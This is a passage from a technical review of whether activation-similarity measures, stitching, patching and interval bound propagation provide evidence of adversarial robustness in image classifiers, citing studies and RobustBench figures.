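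The same researchers also trained 100 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as random noise. Some copies performed much better than others. For each layer, the researchers checked whether copies whose activations on clean pictures were further from those of the best copy did worse on the corrupted ones. The average rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. These corruptions aren't attacks, but the result is discouraging for attempts to infer robustness from activations on clean pictures. The measures tracked coarser differences better. When the set included layers from every depth, CKA had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.37 with differences in what a simple classifier could learn from each layer.

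CKA can also be high for reasons that have little to do with the networks. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) cites Davari and colleagues, who found high CKA between the early layers of networks with very different functions. Klabunde and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2022), who found that the choice of pictures can determine the scores in early layers. This is probably because two nearly identical pictures produce similar activations in almost any early layer, whatever the network has learned.

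These criticisms matter for Cianfarani and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes distant layers more alike. They got similar results with the Procrustes distance and a version of CCA, so the weight that CKA gives to large directions probably doesn't explain the pattern. But they applied all three measures to activations from the same pictures, so Cui and colleagues' criticism still applies.

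Adversarial training made the layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50 less alike on a different score, frame CKA, used by Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues (2022) in *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*. They made 19 slight alterations to a single picture, such as a small rotation or a change in brightness, and recorded the direction in which each one moved a layer's activations. Frame CKA compares how these directions are arranged in two layers. This result and the earlier finding that adversarial training makes layers more alike can both be right, since ordinary CKA describes the positions of many pictures relative to one another, while frame CKA describes the surroundings of one picture. The earlier finding would then apply only to the kind of similarity that ordinary CKA measures.

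### Do robust networks become alike?

Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial training makes separate networks converge. Jones and colleagues argued in 2022 that it does. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Jones's team found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had highly similar activations and relied on similar properties of the picture, while ordinary networks did not. The team proposed that robust networks are similar whatever their architecture or random starting weights. If so, researchers could study one robust network in detail and apply much of what they learn to the others.

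Kvinge and colleagues report that frame CKA supports this, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They describe the result as similarity between architectures, yet the heatmaps compare only ResNet-50 networks. They also compared each network with one trained at an attack limit of 5, where the limit applies to the total length of the perturbation (its ℓ2 norm) rather than to each pixel. A network trained at a limit of 3 was more similar to it than one trained at 0.1, but this could be because networks trained at closer limits end up more similar. A better test would compare two networks trained at 0.1 with each other, and then two trained at 3 with each other.

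Klabunde and colleagues compared pairs of networks in this way, and both networks in a pair always had the same training limit. They used up to seven architectures on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They measured similarity with CKA, Procrustes, nearest-neighbour Jaccard and a fourth measure that compares the topology of the activations, such as how points connect into clusters and loops.

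On ImageNet, all four measures showed the penultimate layers becoming more alike as robustness increased, so the result of Jones and colleagues was not an artefact of CKA. On the other two datasets, only Jaccard was significantly related to robustness. This is evidence against a general rule, but it is not very strong. The 100-class comparison had only four architectures, and so six pairs, and its similarity scores were high overall, so they may have had little room to rise. At the highest training limit, the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%, and networks that have learned a task to such different degrees may differ for that reason alone.

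Klabunde and colleagues also counted how often two networks gave a picture the same label, right or wrong, and found that this agreement fell as the networks became more robust.

Part of the fall in agreement could come from lower accuracy. If two networks have accuracies of a and b, only one is right on at least |a − b| of the pictures, so they can agree on at most 1 − |a − b|. An ordinary ResNet-18 and a much wider ResNet scored 69.8% and 77.9% on ImageNet, so they could agree on at most 91.9% of the pictures. After the strongest adversarial training they scored 53.1% and 69.7%, which lowers the maximum to 83.4%. Klabunde and colleagues show that actual agreement was not close to the maximum, so the lower maximum can't have caused the fall. But they also found that agreement rose relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values. They give this little weight because the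 lowest value would require an unlikely pattern of mistakes.

They next looked for the cause of the disagreements. If two networks disagree on some pictures because they represent them differently, their activations should be less alike on those pictures. On three of the four measures, the activations were more alike. The fourth, Jaccard, was lower by less than one shared neighbour out of ten. CKA is higher by chance in smaller samples, so the comparison is fair only if both groups contain about the same number of pictures.

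The remaining possible cause of the disagreement was the final layer. Klabunde and colleagues removed it from the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new one on clean pictures. With their new final layers, these networks agreed more often than they had before, and more often than ordinary networks did, except in some pairs that included a ResNet-18. The retrained networks were also less accurate than before, which would normally reduce agreement, so lower accuracy can't be the whole reason the robust networks had disagreed.

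Klabunde and colleagues suspect that the original final layers didn't have time to converge, because layers near the input settle first and the final layer receives stable activations only late in training. The new layers may also agree because they were all trained on clean images, while each original layer was trained on attacks made against its own network. Training the new layers on adversarial examples would help distinguish these explanations. Replacing the final layers of ordinary networks would show whether the increase in agreement depends on robust activations. The new layers made the networks more alike but also somewhat less robust.

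### Different pictures with the same activations

A network can also give the same activations to different inputs. A neuron that adds its two inputs outputs 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), and if it is the only neuron in its layer, no later layer can distinguish those inputs. Sabour and colleagues showed in 2015 that slightly perturbing a photograph can bring its hidden activations close to those of an unrelated photograph. If a perturbed photograph of a dog has the same activations in some layer as an unaltered photograph of a cat, a detector that reads only that layer must give the same result for both.

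Researchers can use the same effect to find out which properties of a picture a network relies on. To make an inverted image, Klabunde and colleagues start from a picture s of one class and use gradient descent to change it until its penultimate activations f(s) are close to those of a target picture x from another class:

min over s of ‖f(s) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With an ordinary network, the result looks almost identical to the starting picture, so it is in effect an adversarial example that matches the target's activations across a whole layer, not just its label. With a robust network, parts of the target become visible. In one example, the target was a fish against a dark background, and the images inverted from robust networks gained the fish's fins and texture but not the background.

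Researchers can then show an inverted image made for one network to another. Suppose one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears. Photographs of dogs usually show both, so the two networks may have similar activations on ordinary pictures. An inverted image made for the first network can show fur without ears, and the second network will respond to it differently.

The convergence that Jones and colleagues described is much better supported on inverted images. The activations of different networks became more alike with robustness on all three datasets, and agreement between predictions rose on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though the most robust networks still differed noticeably. Feather and colleagues (2023) studied "model metamers", pictures that a network represents almost identically to a natural one. According to Klabunde and colleagues, networks of the same architecture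 can recognise each other's metamers when these match the natural picture's activations in early layers, and adversarial training improves this recognition. It seems that adversarial training leads networks to rely on more similar properties of a picture without leading them to the same labels.

### Joining robust and ordinary networks

Balogh and Jelasity used stitching to compare robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They cut the networks after one of their eight blocks, trained a joining layer between the frozen parts, and tested the stitched network with AutoAttack.

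With the joining layer trained on clean pictures, every combination was at least as accurate on clean pictures as the less accurate of its two original networks, wherever they were joined. By this test, robust and ordinary networks have compatible representations, even though Cianfarani and colleagues found low CKA between them. But the test doesn't measure accuracy under attack. When the front part came from an ordinary network, the combination lost its robustness if that part contained more than the first few blocks. Even combinations of two robust networks lost their robustness when joined in the first half.

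Balogh and Jelasity then cut a robust network in two and rejoined the parts with a layer trained on clean pictures. A layer that passed the activations on unchanged would have preserved the network exactly. The trained layer instead raised clean accuracy at almost every cut and could reduce robust accuracy substantially, because training on clean pictures favoured clean accuracy over robustness. A loss of robustness after this kind of stitching is therefore not evidence that two representations are incompatible.

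To make a fairer test, they trained the joining layer adversarially.

| Front half | Back half | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Keeps clean and robust accuracy |
| Ordinary | Robust | Keeps some robustness, but only with a cut very close to the input |
| Robust | Ordinary | Keeps clean and robust accuracy with a cut near the output |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Gains no real robustness |

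When training used only adversarial examples, some of the badly matched pairs assigned most pictures to a single class, as some of Mądry and colleagues' small networks had. With ten equally common classes, this gives a robust accuracy of up to about 10%, and the problem was noticeable only from the low clean accuracy.

In the third row, ordinary blocks could replace the robust network's last few blocks, which suggests that its earlier blocks had already dealt with most of the perturbation. But late layers are also easy to match. Balogh and Jelasity point out that activations near the output form clusters by class in both kinds of network, so the joining layer only has to match one set of ten clusters to another. They tested this explanation with a network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers with ten digit classes. When its last layers replaced those of a CIFAR-10 network,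 the stitched network still classified animals and vehicles accurately. A low stitching penalty near the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same things. Jones and colleagues had also stitched robust networks together, but only at the penultimate layer and without measuring robust accuracy.

Balogh and Jelasity find that robust and ordinary networks differ most in the middle, after the early processing and before the activations cluster by class. This fits the table, where neither mixed combination stays robust when the cut is in the middle of the network. Their main experiments cover one architecture and one dataset, so the exact position may differ for other architectures and datasets.

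### Does similarity predict which attacks transfer?

Cianfarani and colleagues found that attacks made against robust networks did about as much damage to ordinary networks as to other robust ones. This casts doubt on the idea that networks with similar activations have similar weaknesses. If they did, we could use a similarity score to predict that an attack made against one would work on another.

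Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer better between networks with more similar activations, using 20 standard convolutional networks and a range of attacks. Using four kinds of correlation, they found no consistent relationship between CKA and the success of transferred attacks. A similarity score that counts only layers at similar depths did no better. Some small networks appeared to show a strong correlation, but Klause and Bunzel discount the result for one of them, AlexNet, because its success rates differed so little between targets. The networks were also a poor sample for detecting a relationship, since the average CKA of a pair ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57.

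Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. They gave it the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For black-box attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate. For versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack that also aim for a chosen class, and which search for very small perturbations, 91% were. But when the tree covered all the attacks that accept any wrong class, its squared error was 25% larger than if it had always predicted the average.

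The successes may have little to do with similarity. Layer counts are probably enough to tell most of the 20 networks apart, and the random split of the data could put the same networks in both the training and the test sets. The tree could then learn, for example, that attacks on SqueezeNet often fail, and predict failure for every attack on SqueezeNet. This would be easiest for attacks whose success hardly depends on which network they were made against, and the successful groups were of that kind. Removing the similarity score from the inputs, or testing on networks absent from the training data, would show whether similarity explains the successes.

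Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on average against the network they were made for, but transferred versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded 92–93% of the time. Attacks normally get weaker when transferred to another network, so the way the study counted successes may have inflated these figures.

A proposed safety test builds on this result. Nobody can test a classifier against every network an attacker might use to prepare an attack, so *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) recommends choosing a few stand-in networks, some with high CKA to the classifier (around 0.55 or more) and some with low CKA (around 0.35 or less), in the hope of exposing more of the classifier's weaknesses. The paper cites the earlier study as evidence that CKA can help estimate the success of black-box attacks, but reports no experiments of its own.

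Using a varied set of stand-ins is sensible whether or not CKA predicts transfer, but we don't know whether choosing them by CKA works better than choosing them at random. A researcher could test this by attacking the same classifier through stand-ins chosen by CKA and through an equal number chosen at random, then comparing how many pictures the classifier gets wrong in each case.

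## What would make an activation comparison evidence of robustness?

If a classifier is robust on a picture, no allowed perturbation changes its answer, including the perturbations nobody has tried. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write this condition for a clean picture x₀ with label y, which in words is

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, the class with the highest score is y

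An activation comparison can't directly check whether a network classifies every allowed version of a picture correctly, because it covers only the pictures that the researcher ran through the network. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and at a limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number values. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, and the claim of robustness is false if the network misclassifies any one of them.

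If a researcher tries 1,000 random perturbations, and the activations barely move and the label never changes, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the allowed perturbations change the label. But 0.3% of the allowed perturbations is still an enormous number, and attackers don't choose at random. PGD searches far better than random sampling, but it also tries only a small number of perturbed images, so its failure to change the label doesn't prove that no allowed perturbation can.

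### Which way the activations move

Even on the pictures that a researcher does try, the size of an activation change doesn't determine the label. Take the last hidden layer of a network with two classes. From its activations h the network computes a margin,

m = w · h + b

and gives the right label if m is positive. The weights w are the readout. If a perturbation shifts the activations by d, the margin changes by w · d. Suppose the readout is (1, 0), which has length 1, b is zero, and the clean activations are (0.08, 0).

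| Shift in activations | Length of shift | New margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.08 | Right |
| (0, 0.5), across the readout | 0.5 | 0.08 | Right |
| (−0.1, 0), against the readout | 0.1 | −0.02 | Wrong |

The larger shift does nothing to the margin, and a shift one-fifth as long flips the label.

With a readout of length 1, a shift can't lower the margin by more than its own length. If no allowed perturbation could move these activations by 0.08 or more, the network would be robust on this picture. So the size of a shift can prove robustness only if it is the largest shift that any allowed perturbation can cause, whereas a comparison gives the largest shift among those tried.

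In the last hidden layer, w · d is therefore more useful to report than the length of d. With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own margin. In earlier layers the harmful direction also differs from picture to picture, because it depends on which later neurons are active.

### Controls

When a defence retrains a network, some of the change in activations may come simply from training it for longer. A researcher can estimate that part by further training several copies of the original model on clean images for the same length of time, each with a different random seed, and measuring how far their activations move.

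Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the defence affects attacks in particular. Suppose an attack shifts a layer's activations by 5.0 in the original model and 2.0 in the defended one, while noise shifts them by 1.0 and 0.4. Both shifts have fallen by 60%, so the layer has become less responsive in general, perhaps because its activations have shrunk. If the noise had still shifted them by 1.0, the defence would have reduced the effect of the attack specifically.

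The control that most often changes the conclusion is a new set of adversarial examples made against the defended model. The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack the maintainers have accepted. The table gives both figures for CIFAR-10 defences that change how a network computes its activations.

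| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy | Same base network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse ranked first in Bunzel's count with its 75.28%. But the operator's gradient is zero wherever it flattens a small variation, which is a form of gradient masking. Under an attack that substitutes a usable gradient, both MeanSparse networks are less accurate than the same networks without the operator.

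The neural ODE block is meant to pull disturbed activations back to a stable point, but adversarial examples made against its base network were enough to reveal its weakness. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, and a query-based attack with many restarts helped to lower its robustness score. An activation comparison could have shown MeanSparse and the ODE block working as intended. MeanSparse does remove small variations in activations, but this didn't make the network harder to fool once the attacker accounted for it.

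### Changing the activations on purpose

A comparison can show that the activations and the label change together. To learn whether the activations affect the label, a researcher has to change them and see what happens to it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes activation patching as running the network on a clean and a corrupted input, copying a chosen activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checking whether the original behaviour returns. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), this tests whether the clean activations are enough to restore the right answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were needed.

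Suppose an attack shifts both neurons in the margin example, from (0.08, 0) to (−0.02, 0.5). The second neuron accounts for nearly all of the change, so it would rank first in a comparison by size. But restoring only its clean value gives (−0.02, 0), and the label is still wrong, whereas restoring only the first neuron's clean value gives (0.08, 0.5) and corrects the label.

Restoring both neurons would also give the right label, but that would be uninformative because, in a network without shortcuts around the layer, copying a whole layer from the clean run makes everything after it identical to the clean run. Patching is informative only when it covers part of a layer and patching other parts of the same size works less well.

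*From Approximation to Emergence* warns that patching can also mislead, because a clean value may not fit the corrupted context, and because several parts of a network may do the same job, so that changing one has no effect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying language models that score answers, flags patched activations outside the normal range because they may trigger behaviour the network never shows otherwise. Its default threshold is 2 on the covariance-based distance that some detectors use. That is too low for a whole layer of 512 neurons, where normal activations typically lie about 23 units from the mean. The threshold should come from held-out clean activations.

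Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, compared a 12-layer vision transformer's activations on 500 clean pictures and their attacked versions. The activations were similar in the first three layers and diverged sharply in the last three. They then scored each neuron's importance as its activation times its gradient, and intervened on the neurons that ranked among the most important only on attacked pictures, multiplying their activations by 0.1. They report 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples without retraining.

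Damping the neurons gives better evidence than the comparison alone, because the researchers changed the neurons and the network then labelled more pictures correctly. To show that those particular neurons were responsible, one would have to damp the same number of other neurons by the same factor and see no such gain. The 77.8% figure is a robust accuracy only if the attack targets the damped network, which is easy to do because multiplying by 0.1 doesn't block gradients. Each test set had 200 pictures, so sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way.

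Removing components of a network can also defend it. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) cites Dyslexify, a defence for CLIP, which is a model that matches pictures with text. Attackers can fool CLIP by writing a misleading word in the picture, and Dyslexify makes this harder by removing the attention heads that pass on information about writing.

However, removing part of a network also disturbs every later layer, whatever that part did. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated this disturbance from the loss of the part's computation. They replaced one block's output with its average over 256 pictures, then repeated the test with a change of the same size but with its channels shuffled. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. In MambaVision-T,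 which mixes two types of block, removing a block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. The loss in MambaVision-T mostly reflects where the disturbance entered the network, so it is weak evidence of what the block had computed.

Removing blocks one at a time can also understate their combined effect. Across three sizes of MambaVision, removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. These experiments concern ordinary accuracy, but the shuffled control would work equally well for robust accuracy.

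Resetting a layer to the weights it had before training is a gentler test than removing it. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) used this test and found that some layers were critical while others barely mattered. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) combined resets with partial retraining. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, median robust accuracy dropped whenever the early layers were left without adversarial training. Balogh and Jelasity's stitched networks also lost their robustness when too many of their early layers came from an ordinary network. But Gowda and colleagues got poor results when they adversarially retrained only the first block. Robust early layers therefore seem necessary but not sufficient for robustness in these networks.

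The 2021 paper also reports that resetting early layers tends to make a network more resistant to adversarial examples. This result is hard to interpret unless the attacker makes new examples against the reset network.

Every such test should report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. If resetting a layer lowers clean accuracy from 88% to 60% and robust accuracy from 50% to 34%, the network still resists the attack on about 57% of the images it classifies correctly, so the layer matters for classification in general. If clean accuracy drops only to 86% while robust accuracy falls to 20%, the layer matters for robustness in particular. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) proposes a score for how much each module of an adversarially trained network contributes to its robustness.

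### Bounding every possible activation

There is one way to learn about activations that does prove robustness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for each neuron that is certain to contain its activation under every allowed perturbation. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and can vary by r in either direction, the next layer's sums have

midpoint = Wc + b
variation = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with all its minus signs removed. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range. If the lowest possible margin over every wrong class is above zero, no allowed perturbation can change the label.

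An example network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and two hidden neurons, A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its margin is A − B − 0.5.

| | Clean input | Range at ε = 0.05 | Range at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Neuron B | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin by IBP | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| True lowest margin | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

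At ε = 0.05 the whole range is positive, so the network is certainly robust on this input. At ε = 0.1 the network is still robust, but IBP can't certify it. The lower bound combines A = 0.8 with B = 0.4, and these values can't occur together, because A is 0.8 only when x₁ is 0.5 and B is 0.4 only when x₁ is 0.7. IBP bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same inputs. Here it certifies the network only for limits below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

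Splitting the problem makes the bound tighter. If we divide the range of x₁ at ε = 0.1 into four equal parts and bound each part separately, the lowest bound on the margin rises from −0.1 to 0.05, which is positive and therefore proves robustness at this ε. Complete verification methods keep splitting as long as necessary, so they can in principle settle every case, but in practice they often run out of time.

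Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss, so the network learns to keep them tight enough to be useful. The table takes its MNIST figures from *CTBENCH* (2024) and its CIFAR-10 figures from Kaulen and colleagues. SABR is a newer method that propagates smaller boxes around adversarial examples.

| Training and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
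|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| IBP, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| SABR, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.96% | – | 64.11% |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% | – | 35.35% |

In the first row, the verifier failed to certify the adversarially trained network on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each, which leaves open whether the network is weak. Although narrow bounds prove that the activations are stable enough, wide bounds may only reflect the method used to compute them.

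The share of pictures certified as robust depends on the verification method. For one CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation limit of 2/255, quick bounds certified 51.35% of pictures, while a complete search certified 63.24%. The complete search is slow. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify one training method's best configurations at that limit when allowing 1,000 seconds per picture, and 208 hours when allowing 100 seconds.

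The bigger drawback is lower accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets about 95% of clean pictures right, while the certified one at 8/255 gets about half. Later methods certify about as many pictures at this limit as the original IBP method did. These figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom of tuning on the test set, and their results were worse when they tuned on separate pictures.

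### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Since certification is so demanding, most researchers rely on strong attacks. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest misclassified picture, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four attacks fail.

A weaker attack can overstate a network's robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

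In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 was the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Robust accuracy is lower on other tasks. Bunzel calculates that the defended models average 32.12% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 and 46.69% on ImageNet at 4/255. Where he could find an ordinary network with the same architecture, the defended one's clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

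*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 105 robust models, using about 1/38 as many forward passes, so the robust accuracies on the RobustBench leaderboard may be too high. The leaderboard also excludes the defences that are hardest to test, because Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues generally accept only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. This rules out most diffusion purifiers. In *RobustBench*, they welcome adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack appears to have overestimated a model's robustness.

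A high rank also applies only to the threat model used in the ranking. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in heavy artificial fog, where an ordinary network scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, though, adversarial training does help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all undefended models to below 10% accuracy, so it is of little use for ranking them.

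### Testing a claimed mechanism

Suppose the designers of an inserted operator claim that it protects a network by flattening 40 particular channels. The following procedure could provide evidence for or against that claim.

1. Write down the prediction first. If the claim is right, applying the operator to those 40 channels alone should keep most of the gain in robust accuracy, and applying it to all the others should lose most of it.
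2. Measure the gain with AutoAttack and then with an attack adapted to the operator. If the defended model does no better than the original, there is no robustness for the mechanism to explain.
3. Choose the channels on one set of pictures and run every later test on another.
4. Compare activations on clean pictures, on new adversarial examples made against each model, and under random noise of the same size. If the defence changes any weights, add copies retrained without it.
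5. Apply the operator to the 40 channels, to all the others, and to several random sets of 40, scaled so that the total change in activations is the same. Attack each altered network afresh and record clean as well as robust accuracy.
6. Check the result against the prediction. If robust accuracy is 50% without the operator, 56% with it everywhere, 55% with it on the 40 channels and 51% with it on random sets or on all the others, the claim has passed a test it could have failed. If random sets also reach 55%, the choice of channels doesn't matter and the claimed mechanism is wrong, even though the defence works.
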